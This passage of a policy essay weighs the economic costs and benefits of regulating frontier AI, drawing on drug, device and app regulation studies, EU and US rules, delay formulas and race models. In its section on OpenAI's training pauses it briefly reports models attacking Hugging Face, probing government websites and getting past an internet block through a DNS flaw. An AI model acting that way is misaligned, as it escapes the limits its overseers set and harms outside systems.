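Peltzman left the law's effects on safety to a longer study. This omission matters less than it might seem, because the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the previous law, and the new law was mainly meant to stop companies selling drugs that didn't work. But this also means that the best-known estimate of the costs of strict approval is mostly about a rule against wasting money on ineffective drugs, rather than a safety rule.

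A policy can also leave people better off even if it leads to fewer new products. Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* examined recent changes that made it easier to sell generic copies of existing drugs. It found that the changes discouraged innovation, because a new drug now earns less before the copies arrive, but that patients gained more from lower prices than they lost from reduced innovation.

### Being first with a medical device

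In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared the first company to bring a type of high-risk medical device to the FDA with the companies that followed. The first companies waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval, which implies a wait of about 28 months, compared with 21 for later companies. Stern estimates that this delay cost more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

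Pioneers' reviews took longer, but the novelty of their technology explained little of the difference. Waits became shorter once the FDA published clear guidelines on what an application should contain, so much of the extra time came from the agency not yet having decided what to ask for. The study measured waiting times, so it doesn't show how many companies gave up on going first, though small companies were less likely to be pioneers.

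In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied what happened when the FDA eased its requirements for some established types of medical device but not others. Where requirements were eased, the quantity and quality of new technology increased, and more companies entered the market. The gains were greatest among small and inexperienced companies.

Rogers also looked at injuries, which few of these studies do, and found no significant increase. Some device types became safer, perhaps because companies with less regulatory protection had more to fear from lawsuits. In a brief for the Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators*, he estimates that Americans could be missing out on up to $55 billion a year in benefits from 2,500 similar device types. That extrapolation is bold because the FDA presumably eased the rules first for the devices it considered safest, and the others might not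 do as well under looser rules.

Studies that only ask companies about regulation are weaker evidence. Manufacturers have complained for years that the EU's stricter medical device rules reduce innovation, but until recently this claim rested largely on their own reports, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. The complaint may well be correct, but a company that dislikes a rule has a reason to overstate its harm. Most of the evidence about AI laws so far also comes from asking companies.

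The studies measured different things, and most of them looked at only one side of the account.

| Study | What it measured | Did it count the benefits of the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Janßen and colleagues | Apps leaving and entering, consumer benefit | No value placed on privacy |
| Aghion and colleagues | Patents | No |
| Peltzman | New drugs, consumer benefit | Waste avoided, but not safety |
| Stern | Approval times and their cost | No |
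| Rogers | New technology, entry, prices | Yes, through injuries and deaths |
| Calel and Dechezleprêtre | Patents | No |

### What the rules cost a frontier developer

Neither California nor New York seems to have published an estimate of what its law costs a developer. The European Commission estimated the cost of the AI Act in 2021, but lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models later, so the estimate doesn't cover them. Estimates of these costs therefore have to rely on comparisons and rough arithmetic.

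Bradford cites a report that America's Fortune 500 companies had spent about $7.8 billion, or $16 million each, on complying with the GDPR by May 2018. If a safety law cost a frontier developer the same, it would add 1.6% to the cost of a single $1 billion model. The real figure could easily be lower, because privacy law affects every database a company owns, while a safety framework concerns a few teams.

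Another way to estimate the cost of compliance is to count the people it requires. As an illustration, a developer might employ 40 people at $500,000 a year each to maintain its framework, run the required tests and write the reports, and pay outside evaluators another $10 million, for a total of $30 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $30 billion in revenue, but 6% for one that has just passed $500 million, where the heavier duties in California and New York begin.

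Most of this spending isn't due to the American laws, because the large developers had safety frameworks and tested their models before any state required them to. S.B. 53 mainly adds legal work, deadlines and the risk of a fine. The EU's rules add more, because their reporting and evaluation duties recur with new models, and developers now release several a year.

Expert time may be scarcer than money, though. Few people know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and an expert who spends a month on a report for the EU has less time to develop better tests. This is the sensible part of Amodei's complaint about pointless paperwork, and it is a reason to keep reports short, limit them to what matters, and let one report satisfy several governments.

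Nothing here includes the cost of waiting for a regulator to approve a finished model, which could be far larger than the paperwork.

### Small firms, open weights and businesses that build on models

Evidence from drugs, devices and apps suggests that rules hurt small companies most. In frontier AI, the thresholds in S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act largely exempt them. The EU requires more, since even a small company that offers a general-purpose model there has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but the expensive safety duties apply only to the most capable models.

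An exemption also creates a threshold, and the French study shows how companies behave near one. A developer with $480 million in revenue won't turn away customers to stay below $500 million, because the growth is worth far more than the compliance costs. But it might delay a large training run or license its technology to a bigger company, and licensing would make the industry more concentrated.

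The same duty is a much heavier burden for open-weight developers. Testing costs them about as much as it costs anyone else, but a model that people can download for free brings in less revenue to pay for it. They also have no control over the copies, so they may be unable to obey a rule that requires developers to monitor or withdraw their models, though that isn't necessarily a defect in the rule. The EU excuses them from some of the documentation unless the model is among the most capable, and California makes no exception for them.

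Businesses that build on other companies' models are by far the largest group, and frontier laws hardly affect them. In Europe, the relevant rules are the AI Act's provisions on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The Commission's 2021 assessment estimated that for an average high-risk system costing €170,000, compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these add 5% to 9% to the price. A company without a quality-management system would also need one, which the study behind the assessment put at €193,000 to €330,000. A bank probably has one already, but for a software firm with €2 million in annual sales, the lower figure is nearly a tenth of revenue.

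A European firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model may well lose a larger share of its revenue to AI regulation than the company that trained the model. Thousands of such firms are trying different things, and nobody knows which will succeed. If the app study's "lost generation" has a counterpart in AI, it is more likely to be among these firms than among the frontier developers.

### The Digital Omnibus

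The EU partly accepted this argument in 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked the Commission to pause both the high-risk duties and the duties for general-purpose models for two years. That November the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

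According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Duties for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, now start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

The Omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models, including the safety duties for the most capable ones, or the date when enforcement began. It kept the bans on practices such as manipulative AI and added one on AI that makes fake nude images of people without their consent or sexual images of children. The new ban applies from December 2, 2026.

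The companies thus got most of what they wanted on high-risk uses and nothing on frontier models. This outcome fits the evidence fairly well, whether or not anyone planned it, because the relief went to the businesses that the rules cost proportionally the most. But people rejected by a faulty hiring tool in 2027 will have less protection.

The duties were delayed partly because of cost and partly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. Without those standards, a company would have had to guess what a regulator would accept. Stern found the same problem at the FDA. Postponing the duties helps only if the standards are ready by the new date, December 2027. Otherwise companies will face the same uncertainty then, and those that prepared early will have wasted their money.

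### What carries over to a handful of very large developers

The app study's results mostly don't apply to frontier AI. The losses in that study came from thousands of small developers giving up, and a company that spends $1 billion on a model won't abandon it over $30 million in compliance costs. Thomas's finding that small drug companies suffered most doesn't apply directly either, as long as small AI companies are exempt. His finding about the largest drug companies is more relevant. If approval became compulsory, the leading AI developers might gain more from weaker competition than they lost from slower development, in which case supporting it would be less of a sacrifice than it looks.

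The drug evidence applies to licensing and to pre-release review with the power to block, but not to disclosure laws such as S.B. 53. The FDA could keep a product off the market indefinitely, and the number of new drugs fell by half or more. Advocates of an "FDA for AI" can't dismiss Peltzman's findings, and they have reason to be wary of review without a deadline, since Congress removed the FDA's deadline in 1962.

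Stern's result probably applies even more strongly to AI. The first company to build a model with a new dangerous ability will face a regulator that has no test for it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The next company will benefit from what the regulator learned. An agency that published its methods soon after each first case would reduce the first company's disadvantage, although it would have to keep some of the hacking tests secret.

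The French study suggests that moderate duties cause a moderate loss of innovation, mainly of small improvements. This could matter for frontier developers, who make many such improvements, but the duties would be a far smaller share of their costs than a works council is for a company with 50 employees.

None of the studies provides much evidence about rare disasters. A study of frontier regulation that measured only new models and patents would miss the disasters that safety rules prevent, so every effective rule would look like a loss.

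Europe may soon provide better evidence of how much regulation delays new models. Developers sell much the same models in Europe and the United States, but of the two, only Europe has had a regulator that can order them to withdraw a model since August 2026. Comparing release dates will show whether European customers begin to get new models months later than Americans. It won't show whether the rules have delayed models everywhere, because, as with the GDPR, there may be no unaffected region to compare.

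## What delay costs and what it buys

Comparing release dates can show how long European customers waited for a model, but not whether the wait was worth it. That depends on how much harm the wait prevented. Suppose a model would be worth *b* a month to society, a review takes *d* months, and the review has a probability *p* of preventing a loss *L*. Waiting pays when

*p* × *L* > *b* × *d*

Suppose a model is worth $1 billion a month, and a review that delays its release by one month might prevent a $200 billion loss. Waiting is worthwhile if the review has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing the loss. If 2% of such models are dangerous and reviewers catch and fix a quarter of those, that chance is exactly 0.5%, so waiting and releasing immediately have the same expected value.

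A billion dollars a month is a plausible value for one model. The Chinese business reporter 刘 (2026) writes in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Anthropic told investors its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. That is about $5.4 billion a month from all its products, and customers presumably get more out of a model than they pay for it. American agencies value a prevented death at roughly $10 million, so a $200 billion loss is equivalent to about 20,000 deaths, which is fewer than influenza causes in the United States in a bad winter.

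### What moves the break-even point

The formula treats a month's delay as a month's benefits lost for good. That is right for a call centre that would have worked faster in March, because it can't recover the lost time later. But a bank that wants to rewrite an old program can do it in April instead, and loses only a month's use of the result. If half of the $1 billion comes from work that can be postponed like this, and money earns 5% a year, the delay costs about $502 million and the break-even chance falls to 0.25%. The cost rises if the review also delays every later model, but a developer can avoid most of that increase by training the next model while reviewers test the current one.

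If patients die waiting, every 100 deaths add $1 billion to the cost of the delay and half a percentage point to the break-even chance. However, delaying a general-purpose model by a month rarely delays a medicine by a month, since a drug that researchers find with AI still spends years in trials. Reviewers could also let medical researchers use the model during the delay.

Delay costs less when users have substitutes. If last month's model, or a competitor's, does 90% of what the new one does, a month's delay costs $100 million and the break-even chance is 0.05%. But if a criminal could do the same damage with a competitor's model, reviewing this one prevents very little. Waiting is therefore worth most when a model has a new dangerous ability but existing models already cover its everyday uses.

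Reviewers also have to decide when to stop testing. Suppose the first month has a 0.6% chance of preventing the loss, the second 0.3% and the third 0.1%. Those months are worth $1.2 billion, $600 million and $200 million. Each costs $1 billion, so the review should end after the first month, regardless of the average value of all three.

The formula is least helpful when nobody can put a limit on *L*. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, and a month's delay would be worthwhile if it had a one-in-80-million chance of preventing them. Nobody can estimate a probability that finely, and the same calculation would justify the next month, and the one after that. Asking what people would do with each extra month avoids this problem, because an idle month has a *p* of about zero, however large *L* is.

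### Kaivanto's rule for imperfect tests

So far the regulator has decided without looking at any test results. In Kaivanto's model, the regulator sees evidence that only partly distinguishes dangerous technologies from harmless ones, and should restrict a technology when

(chance of this evidence if it is dangerous ÷ chance of this evidence if it is harmless) > (chance it is harmless × cost of a mistaken restriction) ÷ (chance it is dangerous × cost of a mistaken permission)

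Suppose again that a month's delay costs $1 billion and the possible loss is $200 billion, and that waiting would certainly prevent the loss. If the model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it, the right-hand side is about 1, so the regulator should wait if a dangerous model is even slightly more likely than a harmless one to produce the test results. If the chance is only 0.05%, the right-hand side is about 10, and the regulator should wait only if a dangerous model would produce the results about ten times as often. If the chance is 5%, the regulator should wait unless a harmless model would produce them about ten times as often. When the tests can't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, the left-hand side is always 1, and the rule becomes almost exactly the break-even formula.

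The weak precautionary and innovation principles are compatible because this rule satisfies both. The strong principles conflict because each rules out trading one thing, nature or the freedom to innovate, for anything else, which means treating one of the errors as infinitely bad. Under strong precaution the right-hand side of the rule is zero, so no test result could justify a release, while under strong innovation it is infinite, so no test result could justify a restriction.

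Distrust of tests can divide people in much the same way. Suppose one group puts the right-hand side at 0.9 and another puts it at 1.1. They barely disagree, so a decent test would usually lead them to the same decision. But if neither group trusts the tests, the first wants to stop every model and the second wants to release every model. Better tests that both groups trust would do more to settle the dispute than more argument about principles.

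Kaivanto concedes that interest groups would contest every number in the rule, and also thinks the uses of a general-purpose model are too open-ended for anyone to identify the costs credibly, which is a serious limitation for frontier AI. The rule is still useful for working out whether two people disagree about the danger, the benefits or the quality of the tests.

### Adopting slowly while learning

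In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman considered how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. In their model, productivity grows faster in every sector that adopts the technology. Society doesn't know whether the technology is dangerous, but learns about the risk over time. If a disaster happens, the damage is larger the more productive the technology has become, and some sectors can't return to their old methods.

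They conclude that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the possible damage also grows faster. Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly, since they don't pay for all the damage. The same rule for every sector helps but generally isn't enough, because a disaster would do more damage in some sectors than in others.

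How much society learns from waiting depends on how often a dangerous technology would cause disasters. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous one causes a disaster in 10% of years. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 13%. If a dangerous one causes a disaster in only 1% of years, the chance falls only to 19%. Society would therefore have to learn about rare catastrophes through deliberate testing. Supporters of permissionless innovation would add that people learn about a technology mostly by using it. That is a reason to begin with limited use in sectors where mistakes do little harm, roughly as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend.

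### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighed faster growth directly against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to use AI before switching it off for good. Jones finds that it should continue as long as

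*v* < *g* ÷ *δ*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the annual risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. With these numbers *g* ÷ *δ* is 10. Jones sets *v* at 6 today, based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and another purchase means less to them.

The result depends heavily on how fast *v* rises. With logarithmic utility, where doubling anyone's consumption adds the same amount of happiness however rich they are, *v* takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people consume 55 times as much, and the cumulative risk that everyone dies has reached 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as many economists believe, society should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and the cumulative risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, *g* ÷ *δ* is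 5, and even a society with logarithmic utility should never start.

In Jones's analysis, the risk that people would rationally accept rises sharply if AI also cures diseases, because a person who is already rich may care little about consuming more but a great deal about living twice as long. This is the best economic argument against long delays, but it depends on AI extending lives by decades, so it doesn't apply to modest improvements in chatbots.

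The annual risk is fixed in this version, so society can only carry on or stop. Advocates of pacing want to slow down to reduce the risk itself. Under Jones's condition, reducing it could be worth a lot even to someone who cares mainly about growth, because halving *δ* raises *g* ÷ *δ* as much as doubling *g*.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. That is over $1 trillion a year. A month's delay costing $1 billion looks small by comparison. But the virus clearly existed, whereas experts disagree about whether the risk from AI is above or below 0.3%.

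### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Everyone else could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products, so they lost only the added benefit of Mythos over those alternatives.

In return, defenders got a head start. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws. These findings support withholding the model from attackers, who need to exploit a flaw to do damage. They are less encouraging about how much the head start helped defenders, who mostly need to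 find and fix flaws.

The seven months also roughly limit how long the restriction could help. If other developers stay on the trend, one of them will have a similar model by about November whatever Anthropic does. To judge whether the head start was worthwhile, outsiders would need to know how many serious flaws the chosen organisations fixed in those months that they wouldn't have found with older tools. A lack of major attacks wouldn't show that the head start helped, since there might have been none without it.

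On June 9, after only about two months, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This sacrifices much less value than holding back the whole model. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, the filter wrongly diverts 1% of the harmless ones, and the weaker model is 80% as useful. Users would then lose 0.2% of the model's value, or $2 million of the $1 billion a month. At the break-even point, where withholding the model has no net benefit, a filter that prevents only half as much harm as withholding would leave society almost $500 million a month better off.

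With these numbers, the filter diverts 1,000 harmless requests for each malicious one. The burden isn't spread evenly, because many of the harmless requests would come from security researchers and biologists, whose honest work looks most like an attack. The benefit depends on how easily attackers can disguise their intent. Anthropic can measure how many harmless requests the filter diverts, and outside testers can measure how often they get past it, so this is one of the few precautions whose drawbacks and benefits people could check.

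The government took Fable 5 off the market three days after its release. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, counted twenty days before Anthropic's best models returned. The interruption doesn't seem to have hurt the company for long, since its annualised revenue passed $65 billion within weeks. Its customers' losses are harder to estimate. A survey of how many went back to an older model and how much slower they worked would have given a rare direct measurement of *b*.

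### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI has paused training twice. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: its models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

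The pause affected customers very little at first. According to 刘, Sam Altman still expected new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. The monitoring introduced with the pause may cause more delay. OpenAI wants the system to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If the company has a fixed number of chips and monitors everything in a training run, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks, so each such run would be delayed by as much time as the pause took.

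Outsiders can't easily tell what the pause achieved. 刘 quotes internet users who doubt that anyone outside OpenAI could verify its reasons, and a suggestion that laboratories might start citing safety whenever a training run is going badly. The worry is fair, but OpenAI's investors were unhappy with its growth at the time, so stopping wasn't an obvious way to please them.

The second pause is better evidence. OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Experimental models had got around a block on internet access by exploiting a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). Training resumed on October 1 after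 11 days. OpenAI probably didn't pause twice in three months only for show, but needing a second pause so soon suggests that the first hadn't fixed enough.

OpenAI said it had tightened security and barred internet access before resuming training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It made that statement on October 23, about three weeks after the restart. An embedded evaluator could have confirmed on the day of the restart that these measures were in place.

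### Anthropic's six weeks

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause in August. By the end of November, it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety-related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

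*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who reported the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low.

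Delaying one training run can matter a good deal to a company's business but do very little to slow AI progress as a whole. If Anthropic postpones a run until January, it may release its next product six weeks late. Meanwhile, its researchers keep looking for better training methods with the models they already have, and can use what they find when the run starts.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström was almost speechless at how short this wait was. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car. If there are six more generations of models, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to 84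 days.

Other measures might gain more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies limit the share of their computing power they use to make models more capable, and use the rest for customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

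| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
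| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

These estimates are less independent than they look. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, and Larsen and Dean published theirs on the group's blog. The waiting-period figures also assume that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. The ranking is more believable than any single number, because limiting research would plausibly slow progress more than delaying one training run.

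Anthropic mainly wanted to make the next model safer. If it had only wanted to postpone dangerous AI, gaining two or three days from six weeks would have been a terrible result. A hundred people working for six weeks do about twelve person-years of work, and if they stay in their new jobs, moving them may matter more than the delay.

It will be hard to tell whether the work succeeds. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, but the company would be judging its own progress. It could make the promise easier to check by publishing a list of the protections it wants in place before training starts and having someone else confirm them. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could do this.

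### Open-weight models

In all these cases the developer could still reverse its decision, but it can't once it has released a model's weights. Kaivanto would count the lost chance to decide later, with better tests, as part of the harm of mistakenly permitting a release.

The expected loss from releasing a model can be much larger if its weights are public. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of having a dangerous ability that would cause $10 billion of harm a month. If the model is closed and the developer needs two months to notice the ability and withdraw the model, the expected loss is $200 million. If the weights are public and attackers find them useful for three years, it is $3.6 billion, or 18 times as much.

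That overstates the harm if somebody else would soon have published an equally dangerous model. If the next one is six months away, this release is responsible for only six months of extra harm, or $600 million. If a similar model is already available for download, blocking this one prevents almost no harm and deprives people of its benefits. Hospitals can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and researchers can study its inner workings. The decision is therefore hardest when a model would be the first open-weight model to reach a given dangerous ability.

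How soon that happens after a closed model reaches the same point depends on how far open-weight models trail. Epoch AI put the gap at about a year in late 2024 and about three months on average in October 2025. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones. He was comparing countries rather than types of release, and he has an interest in the comparison because he heads an American company that sells closed models. None of these figures is specific to hacking or biology, where the gap may be different. Still, three months to a year is a reasonable working range.

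Restricting a closed model therefore gives defenders a few extra months, which help only if they use them. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, though hospitals and water companies often take longer to install the fixes. Defences against a new disease take longer still, so a few months' warning about a model that could help someone create such a disease would help much less. A longer delay would require open-weight developers to wait too, and most of the leading ones are beyond the reach of American and European regulators.

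A cautious developer can offer the model through its own servers for a few months and publish the weights later. Most users get most of the benefits straight away, and the developer can still withdraw the model if something goes wrong. But a few months without problems would only show how the model behaves with its safeguards on. Before publishing the weights, the developer would also have to let testers remove the safeguards and train the model to do harm, since some people who download it will try to do the same.

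## Whether restraint hands the lead to rivals

Competition can turn an otherwise worthwhile delay into a mistake. Suppose the United States makes its companies wait three months to release a model, and a Chinese company releases an equally dangerous one in the meantime. Americans lose three months of benefits and face the danger anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent relied on this reasoning in November 2026, when he called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

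The argument works only if the rival is close enough behind for the delay to matter and wouldn't slow down as well.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

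If nobody knows how capable any team is, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε* ÷ *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, which happens at

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if that is more than 1. When *μ* is 1 and two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, both choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

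More surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little when the other team is close behind. This is the best reason to want a large lead over China, because a developer that is far ahead can be careful without being overtaken. But a lead protects a country only if it is willing to give up some of that lead for safety.

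The model has a single finish line, whereas real developers release several models a year and the runner-up still has customers.

### When two developers both cut safety

A smaller example without a finish line shows the same trap. Two developers share a market worth $10 billion in profit. They get $5 billion each if they make the same choice about safety, but if only one cuts safety, it gets $8 billion and the other $2 billion. Each developer that cuts safety also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost both companies $20 billion. Their expected profits, in billions of dollars, are:

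| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 6 |
| A cuts safety | A 6, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A earns $1 billion more by cutting safety whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both cut safety and end up with $1 billion each, when they would have had $5 billion each if both had been careful. This happens whenever the business a developer gains by cutting safety ($3 billion here) is larger than the expected loss it adds for itself ($2 billion). If the accident would cost each company $40 billion, both would be careful without any rule.

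Now suppose a law imposes an expected penalty of $2 billion on any developer that cuts safety. If B is careful, A now earns $4 billion by cutting safety and $5 billion by being careful. If B cuts safety, A loses $1 billion by doing the same and breaks even by being careful. Both developers are therefore careful, and each makes $4 billion more than it did without the law. A developer could sincerely ask for such a law while cutting safety because there isn't one.

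A law that bound only A would leave A with nothing, but it would still cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. In the race model, a team that is careful on its own may simply lose to a careless one. Accidents inside a laboratory are more like the example in the table, because each careful developer removes some of the risk. A downloadable model that can help make a biological weapon is more like the race, because one careless developer is enough to create the danger.

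There is some evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a repeated race in pairs. Each round, safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development both when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. However, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often participants chose unsafe development, which weakens the case that fear of an accident would restrain a race.

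### Companies under one law, countries under several

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete under the same American laws, so their fear of losing customers to one another is an argument for a common rule.

National regulation can give a competitive advantage only to developers it doesn't cover, and there are fewer of them than there seem to be. The EU's AI Act covers any general-purpose model offered in the EU, wherever it was trained, so a Chinese developer gains no advantage over an American one there. It could still gain customers in other countries, and China could gain an advantage in military and internal uses that foreign regulators can't see.

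### How far China is behind

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In a separate comparison of open-weight and closed models, it finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

Other sources measure the gap as a percentage of test scores, and their figures vary a lot. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index had put it at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), said it fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. By October it was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions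 are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a few points on a test can represent many months of work. Even estimates in months depend on the method. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 154 in May, and a Chinese model scores 152 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind if compared with the first American model, but four months behind if compared with the second. For this reason, the newsletter writer scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' results in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A fair summary is that Chinese models are about four to nine months behind.

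Whether a rule could erase that lead depends on whether it slows releases or research. If a 30-day review delays each release while the developer trains its next model, a seven-month lead shrinks to six months and stays there. Pacing slows research itself. If American progress ran at three-quarters of its normal speed and Chinese progress didn't slow, the lead would shrink by three months a year and disappear in a little over two years.

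If the leading developer slowed down, Chinese progress would probably slow somewhat too, because developers who are behind learn from the leader's products and would have less to copy. They sometimes copy by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

### Chips and China's own rules

American policy also affects how fast China can advance in AI. In November 2026, the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. That month the Commerce Department moved to restrict the computing power they rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind".

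Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits if Congress believes this. The claim is plausible, but Chinese models have remained within months of the frontier despite years of export controls, partly by using computing power more efficiently.

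If chips matter that much, the argument that safety rules would hand China the lead becomes weaker. A government worried about its lead could tighten chip controls while requiring a month of testing, and the controls would probably do more to preserve that lead than skipping the tests would.

China also has rules. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules are largely about political control, and they exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they provide little protection against an engineered epidemic. But Chinese developers kept up while facing a kind of government check that no American state requires.

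### Whether developers leave

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He took it back within days, and OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice.

Some companies have withheld AI products from Europe. Apple delayed its AI features there until April 2025, blaming the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. That same month, the licence for Meta's Llama 4 models excluded developers based in the EU. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation when it withheld similar models earlier, and its main dispute with regulators was over training on Europeans' posts. Europeans did lose out, but mostly because of privacy and competition law. There seems to be no public case of a developer moving its headquarters or cancelling a frontier model because of a safety rule. OpenAI and Anthropic are still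 based in San Francisco eleven months after California's S.B. 53 took effect.

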